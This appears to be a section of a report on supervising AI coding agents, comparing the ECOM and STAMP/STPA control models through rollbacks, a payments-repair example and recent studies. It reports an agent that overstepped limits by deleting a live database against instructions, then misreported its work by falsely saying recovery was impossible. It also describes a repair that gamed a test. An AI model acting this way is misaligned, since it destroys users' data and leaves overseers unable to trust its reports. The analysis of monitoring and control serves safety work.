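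The parts of the system must also work together after a rollback, because undoing only part of a change can break a service that was still working. For example, if the agent renamed a database field and the supervisor restores only the code, the old code will look for a field that no longer exists.

In ECOM's terms, the supervisor first works at the tracking layer to stop the damage, then moves up to monitoring and targeting before returning to individual edits. A supervisor in a hurry may stay at the tracking layer and correct one wrong total after another without noticing that the code keeps producing more.

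### What a rollback restores

Checkpoints are saved states to which a person can return. They differ in what they cover:

| What the agent changed | What can restore it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the last saved version | Version control | Work done since that version |
| Files edited during the session | The agent software's checkpoints | Changes made by commands instead of the editing tool |
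| Records in a database | A backup, if one exists | The loss of genuine records added since the backup |
| Sent messages | Nothing | The recipients have read them, and can only receive a correction |
| Payments or orders in another company's system | A refund or cancellation | Fees, delays and anything the other company has already done |
| A password published by mistake | A new password | Whatever someone copied while the old one worked |

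None of these methods restores the supervisor's understanding. After a rollback, the files are in a known state, but the supervisor may still not know why the agent failed. If they restart the agent with the same instructions, it may fail the same way again.

A case from July 2025 shows why the supervisor should check what can be recovered instead of asking the agent. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his posts on X at the time, the agent deleted the live database although he had told it to make no more changes. It then told him a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one anyway and it worked.

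Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post that the agent had deleted live data and called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company had backups and was starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically. That separation would prevent this kind of deletion even if an agent ignored an instruction, whereas the rollback only limited the damage.

The false claim about the rollback could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have rebuilt the data by hand or given up on it. The agent's log could show which command had run, but confirming whether a backup existed required checking Replit's systems. A supervisor should look for backups directly and, where possible, restore one to a separate copy before changing anything else. This is a single incident, known mainly from the accounts of the two people involved,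 so it is weak evidence of how often agents make such claims.

### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, goes further than Bainbridge. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of agents weakens the attention, judgement and skill that supervising them requires. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this claim than for others:

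| Part of the claim | Evidence from users of agents | Evidence carried over from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors pay less attention | Interviews, personal accounts, and the testers who caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session | Studies of people watching for rare signals |
| They lose track of the work | Developers who felt distant from code they had not written | The navigation experiment and studies of driving |
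| They lose skills they once had | No before-and-after measurement in the paper | Process operators and other forms of automation |
| Beginners never acquire the skills | No direct measurement in the paper | Research on learning with AI assistants |

The paper also cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But they were not supervising an agent, and a difference in brain activity during a task does not establish a lasting loss of skill.

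*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) gives firmer evidence about beginners. In this randomised trial, 52 mostly junior software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which a person taking over from an agent would need to do. But the participants used a chat assistant for a short task, and the quiz measured what they had just learned, so the trial cannot show whether an experienced programmer loses skill after a year of supervising agents.

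*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It responds that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions and requires the person to follow a plan as it unfolds. This difference is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to supervise, but it does not measure how much ability people lose. To measure that, researchers could randomly assign developers to work with or without agents for six months. Each developer would then take over the same half-finished task without AI help, and the researchers would record how long it took them to find a planted fault.

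The paper recommends that supervisors regularly do the underlying work without AI. Bainbridge similarly proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A supervisor of coding agents could, for example, practise recovering a deliberately broken copy of a project. This takes little effort, so it may be worthwhile even while the size of the skill loss is uncertain.

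### Letting a fresh agent do the recovery

The person may not need to return to the lower layers. A new agent can read the log and the changed files in minutes, and it does not get out of practice. Bainbridge herself thought that failures lasting only seconds required an automatic response. Suppose a person needs two hours to recover a failed job alone, while a new agent needs 10 minutes and the person spends 20 reviewing its work. Even if one in five of the agent's recoveries went wrong and took another three hours to fix, the average would be 66 minutes.

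That estimate assumes that the review exposes the bad recoveries. A fresh agent has no memory of the failed session, which helps if the old agent was pursuing a mistaken idea. But if it learns the state from the old agent's summary, it may inherit the mistake, and if it runs on the same model, it may misread the evidence in the same way. It would be safer to give the fresh agent the original goal, the raw log and read-only access, and to ask it for a list of changes before allowing it to repair anything.

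The supervisor would still have to make the decisions at the targeting layer. An agent can calculate that restoring the backup would erase 340 payments, but someone responsible for the shop has to decide whether that loss is acceptable. That person needs to understand the options, but doesn't necessarily need to write the database commands.

Fresh agents would also change which failures reach people. If they handled nine recoveries out of ten, the supervisor would take over only in the tenth, after two agents had failed. The cases that reached the supervisor would tend to be the hardest, and the supervisor would have had less practice on easier ones. Bainbridge anticipated this when she wrote that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

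## Layered control loops compared with STAMP safety control structures

After a supervisor recovers from a failed job, preventing another failure may require changes outside the work they shared with the agent. In the payments repair, someone had let the agent write to a database that several teams use, and nobody had limited which records it could delete. ECOM describes how a person and an agent divide control of a job, but it gives little guidance on the managers and regulators who set the conditions for the job. STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) includes them. It also divides control into layers, but its layers are ranks of authority.

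### Rasmussen's hierarchy of risk management

STAMP builds on a hierarchy that Rasmussen (1997) described in *Risk management in a dynamic society*. Legislators pass laws, regulators and industry associations turn the laws into rules, and companies turn the rules into policy. Managers make plans within that policy, and staff at the bottom act on the hazardous physical process. Reports and observations travel back up. Rasmussen treated the hierarchy as one control system meant to keep the process within safe limits.

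The levels respond to change at very different speeds. According to Rasmussen, American regulators typically needed 6 to 10 years to write detailed safety rules, by which time the technology had changed. One answer was to give employers a general duty to provide workplaces free from recognised serious hazards, and leave the details to the companies, which know their own machines.

Rasmussen also argued that major accidents seldom happen because independent errors coincide. People under pressure to save money and effort gradually work closer to the limit of what is safe. Before the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster, different people decided on cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking. Each tried to be cost-effective, and none could easily see how their decisions combined. Extra defences can hide this drift, because breaching one of several has no visible effect. Rasmussen therefore recommended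 making the limits of safe operation visible and letting people practise working near them.

### Safety constraints and process models

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson published STAMP in 2004 and developed it in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Its basic concept is the safety constraint, a limit that a system must not cross, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Accidents happen when controllers fail to enforce these constraints. This can happen when a part breaks, but also when every part works as designed.

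In one chemical plant, for example, engineers had programmed a computer to respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving every setting unchanged. Someone added a catalyst to the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and kept the flow low, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. The computer had followed its instructions exactly, but they did not include the constraint that cooling must match the reaction.

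Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, explains that each controller, human or automated, acts on a process model, a representation of the current state of the process that feedback updates. In the Turkish Airlines crash, the autothrottle's process model placed the aircraft just above the runway, while the crew apparently believed that the autothrottle was holding their selected speed. Both models were wrong, and neither controller received feedback that would have corrected the error.

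Leveson also defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. This suits software, which does not wear out at a measurable rate. But the definition gives a company no obvious way to compare the cost of a control with the harm it prevents.

### Two kinds of layer

ECOM's layers are control loops that run at different speeds, and one person can run all of them, whereas STAMP's levels are parties with authority over those below. A supervisor who sets a goal, edits the plan and corrects a command works at three or four of ECOM's layers but at only one of STAMP's levels. Higher levels of STAMP do not necessarily act more slowly, since a manager's order to stop every agent might take effect within a minute.

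| | ECOM | STAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A joint cognitive system and its loops | Controllers and the processes they control |
| Time | Each layer has its own typical speed | Any action can come too early or too late, but levels have no set speed |
| Normal work | The main subject, whether it goes well or badly | A possible source of accidents, even when every part works as designed |
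| Output | A description of who controls each layer and what passes between layers | Safety constraints, and reasons why controllers might not enforce them |
| Typical use | Studying crews and drivers, and assessing support systems | Analysing hazards during design, and investigating accidents |

### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies STAMP to accidents that have not happened yet. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, summarise its four steps:

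1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to those losses.
2. Draw the control structure, with each controller's actions and the feedback it receives.
3. Identify the control actions that could be unsafe.
4. Work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to take it when it is necessary, take it when it is unnecessary, take it at the wrong time, or continue it for the wrong length of time. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to be especially hard to get right when an AI system works faster than the people controlling it.

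### An STPA analysis of the payments repair

Suppose an analyst wants to prevent two losses in the payments repair: the shop refunds more than customers paid, and other teams lose their records. The corresponding hazards are that the live service allows a refund larger than the remaining balance, and that the agent can delete records the payments team does not own. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint for the whole system, such as "the agent must never be able to delete another team's records."

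The control structure has four controllers, with the database at the bottom:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | The supervisor's working conditions and the agent's access | Grants database access, sets review rules and workloads | Incident reports and audits |
| Supervisor | The agent | Sets the task, approves plans and commands, stops the run | Prompts, logs and test results |
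| Agent software | The model's requests | Allows or blocks each tool call | The requested command and the permission rules |
| Model | The code and the database | Requests queries, edits and deletions | Command output and test results |

The agent software controls the model by blocking requests, and it carries out the requests it allows. It will carry out deletions without controlling them if nobody has written a rule about them.

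The analyst then goes through the control actions and derives a constraint from each unsafe one:

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when necessary | The supervisor does not stop a deletion that has spread to other teams' records | The database must halt any deletion that goes beyond the approved number of records |
| Taken when it creates a hazard | The model requests a deletion with the argument "all" | The agent's account must not be able to delete other teams' records |
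| Wrong time | The supervisor approves the clean-up before anyone has counted the records | The software must show the count before it asks for approval |
| Wrong duration | The agent keeps its permission to write to the database after the repair | The software must withdraw the permission when the job ends |

Loss scenarios explain why these things might happen. The supervisor may approve the deletion because they believe it covers only the 12 trial refunds mentioned in the plan, and a prompt that shows only the command does not correct that belief. The model may have taken "all" to mean all of the payments team's trial data. A correct action can also have no effect, as when the supervisor stops the agent but the database finishes the deletion it has already started.

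The limit on the agent's account is the most useful of the four constraints because it holds even if the supervisor and the model are both mistaken. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, points out that STAMP treats a redesign that eliminates a hazard as the best remedy.

### What each analysis finds and misses

In the ECOM reading, the last chance to prevent the deletion was at the tracking layer, where the wrong word appeared in the command. STPA shows that the company could also have prevented it weeks earlier by giving the agent an account with narrower permissions, and nobody would then have had to notice the word. STPA also identifies the leftover write permission, which did no harm during the repair and so does not appear in a description of how the work went.

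ECOM is better than STAMP at exposing the quick repair, in which the agent filled in the blank field just to pass the test and so made a targeting decision. That command breaks no rule and deletes nothing, so an analyst who lists only hazards to the database would not flag it as unsafe.

An STPA analyst could also catch the quick repair by treating "report the repair as finished" as a control action, which is unsafe if live refunds are still wrong. But someone would first have to suspect that the test could pass while live refunds stayed wrong. An ECOM analyst is more likely to raise that possibility because they must establish who sets the goal and whether anyone has changed it.

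The two models also classify a supervisor's mistakes differently. If one supervisor misreads a command and another loses track of the whole plan, STPA describes both as having an inaccurate process model. ECOM places the two mistakes in different layers, which matters because a clearer prompt might help the supervisor who misread the command but would do little for the one who lost track of the plan.

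### STPA applied to AI agents

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic case, built from public documents, of a coding agent that a leading AI developer uses internally. They drew a control structure with three controllers: a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the agent, which acts on the company's code. One unsafe action they highlight is a shutdown command that arrives after the harm has occurred. This can happen without any component failing, for example if the oversight team recognises the problem in time but has to follow a slow decision procedure, or if a warning waits in a queue.

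They also applied Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which maps a system's functions and how ordinary variations in them combine. They found problems that can develop while the controls still work as designed. For example, permission exceptions accumulate, and people remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. A new model can also suddenly make monitoring out of date. Reviewers may read the agent's explanation first and then check whether the code matches it, instead of judging the code independently.

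Carlucci and colleagues also used a method that checks published safety plans for gaps. The plans named someone who could authorise a model's temporary use before a full audit, but nobody with the corresponding power to restrict its use. The researchers note that companies may have assigned that power without publishing it. The study had no operational data, so none of its findings shows that a problem has occurred.

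Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, used STPA to derive rules that software can enforce. In their example, an agent resolves calendar conflicts. A user books a medical appointment that overlaps with a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague to explain why, revealing the user's treatment. The harm comes from reading the calendar and then sending an email, although neither tool malfunctioned.

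Doshi and colleagues listed what each affected person values, used those values to identify possible losses, and derived two requirements. Emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must notify every attendee of a change. They then restated these requirements as precise rules about which data each tool may receive and the order in which certain calls must occur. The software would block forbidden flows, require necessary ones, allow safe ones and ask the user about the rest.

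In a formal model of the agent, an automated search quickly found ways to leak private data when no rules applied, but found none when they did. The search covered only sequences of limited length, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the enforcement software. The rules also depend on correct labels, so an appointment wrongly marked as public could still leak. Even so, their approach would take less of people's attention than routine permission prompts, because users would decide only when a loss was possible.

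*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The controllers include the model, the software that validates its output and an on-call engineer. The analysis produced 21 principles for the tool's output and 8 for the system around it, each enforced at a specific point in the code. Carlucci and colleagues had used language models to generate candidate loss scenarios, and they warn that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider.

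### Three methods and one robot

Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues (2021), in *Teaming with industrial cobots*, compared STAMP with two other methods by applying them to a robot that shares a workspace with a person. The robot has an arm on a mobile platform, which drives itself between tasks, locks in place while the operator uses the arm to lift objects, and follows the operator along a wall while they drill holes.

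Besides STAMP and FRAM, the researchers used Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), which represents tasks, agents and information as networks. All three methods drew attention to how the robot changes automation mode:

| Method | What it represents | What it showed about the modes |
|---|---|---|
| STAMP | Controllers, commands and feedback | Gripping both handles also affects how the platform moves, perhaps without the operator's knowledge |
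| FRAM | 23 functions and the links between them | Guiding the arm by hand affects functions throughout the system |
| EAST | Networks of tasks, agents and information | Managing the modes had five outgoing links, and no other task had more than two |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same researchers applied every method to a scenario they had written from a press release, a video and technical documents. The central role of the modes may therefore reflect how they described the robot. They also drew STAMP's control structure but carried out STPA in a separate paper. Their comparison shows what kind of result each method gives, but not which method finds more real hazards.

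Adriaensen and colleagues consider STAMP better suited to early design because it leads to specific constraints. They consider FRAM and EAST better suited to systems already in use, and they recommend combining methods.

### Objections to STAMP and ECOM

A STAMP control structure is usually a single drawing, and permission exceptions could accumulate for a year, as in the FRAM analysis by Carlucci and colleagues, without changing a box or an arrow. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, made a similar criticism of traditional hazard analysis, faulting it for concentrating on failures in static designs. Her 2026 paper describes accidents as the result of a dynamic process. She also proposes recording the assumptions behind a safe design and watching for signs that they no longer hold.

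Her reply is convincing for STAMP as a theory, but an STPA analysis stays current only if someone keeps checking whether its assumptions still hold. In the payments repair, the analyst might have assumed that the supervisor handles one agent at a time. If the company later assigns the supervisor five agents, the control structure diagram stays the same, but the supervisor may no longer be able to enforce the constraints.

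Another objection is that STAMP works from the top down, while influence in real organisations also runs upwards. Carlucci and colleagues describe agents whose code and tests gradually become the standard by which people judge the agents' later work. STPA can cover this effect, and Carlucci and colleagues include it in their list of hazards. The control structure diagram still makes it easy to overlook, because the upward arrows represent feedback, not changes to the controller.

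*Unsafe at any AUC* raises the more general problem that an analysis is valid only within the boundary the analyst has drawn, and that the more detailed it is, the more easily people may mistake passing it for being safe. This would apply to any method, but one that ends in a list of satisfied constraints seems particularly prone to it.

ECOM is weaker in that it has no comparable procedure. It does not specify where to start, how to assign an action to a layer, or when the analysis is complete. Hollnagel and Woods partly answer this by saying that the number of layers is not crucial, which implies that analysts should fit the model to the work. Hollnagel's FRAM does have set steps: identify the functions, identify how each varies, work out how the variations combine, and decide how to manage them. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, discusses FRAM and the role of performance variability, which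 bear on ECOM only indirectly.

Following a procedure does not guarantee agreement either. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts could draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same documents. They argue that the methods allow others to check these judgements but do not eliminate them. ECOM analysts could get some of the same benefit by writing down why they assigned each action to a layer.

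Hollnagel criticized his own abandoned method for concentrating on how actions fail. The same criticism would apply to STPA, because its four categories are all ways an action can be unsafe. An analyst using them would have little reason to ask how supervisors usually catch bad commands, and might recommend a change that removes the information supervisors rely on to catch them.

### Using STPA and ECOM together

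An analyst can use STPA to derive the constraints and then use ECOM and COCOM to check whether a person could enforce them in time. The following times for the payments repair are invented:

| Constraint | ECOM layer | Time available | Time a person needs | Who should enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a deletion that has gone beyond the 12 trial refunds | Tracking | 2 seconds | 40 seconds | The database |
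| Restrict the clean-up to the payments team's records | Regulating | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | The supervisor, or the software by default |
| Confirm that live refunds are correct before release | Monitoring | 2 hours | 30 minutes | The supervisor |
| Decide whether agents should use the shared database at all | Targeting | 1 week | 1 day | The company |

The time condition rules out assigning the first constraint to the supervisor, although STPA alone might do so because the supervisor has the authority to stop the agent. The software should probably also enforce the restriction on the clean-up, because one interruption of more than a minute would leave the supervisor too little time.

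Constraints that a person can meet separately may be impossible to meet together. Suppose five agents finish repairs at the same time and all have to be released within two hours. Checking the live refunds takes 150 minutes, so the supervisor cannot finish in time. The analyst could stagger the releases, add a second reviewer, or automate part of the check.

Every reassignment changes the control structure, so the analyst has to return to STPA. A database that halts large deletions is a new controller with its own unsafe actions. It might stop a legitimate clean-up of 500 records halfway through, or act on an approved number that is out of date. If it often blocks harmless work, the team may raise the limit to 5,000 to save time. The accidental deletion of 3,012 records would then go through, and nobody would see any sign beforehand that the database could no longer stop it.
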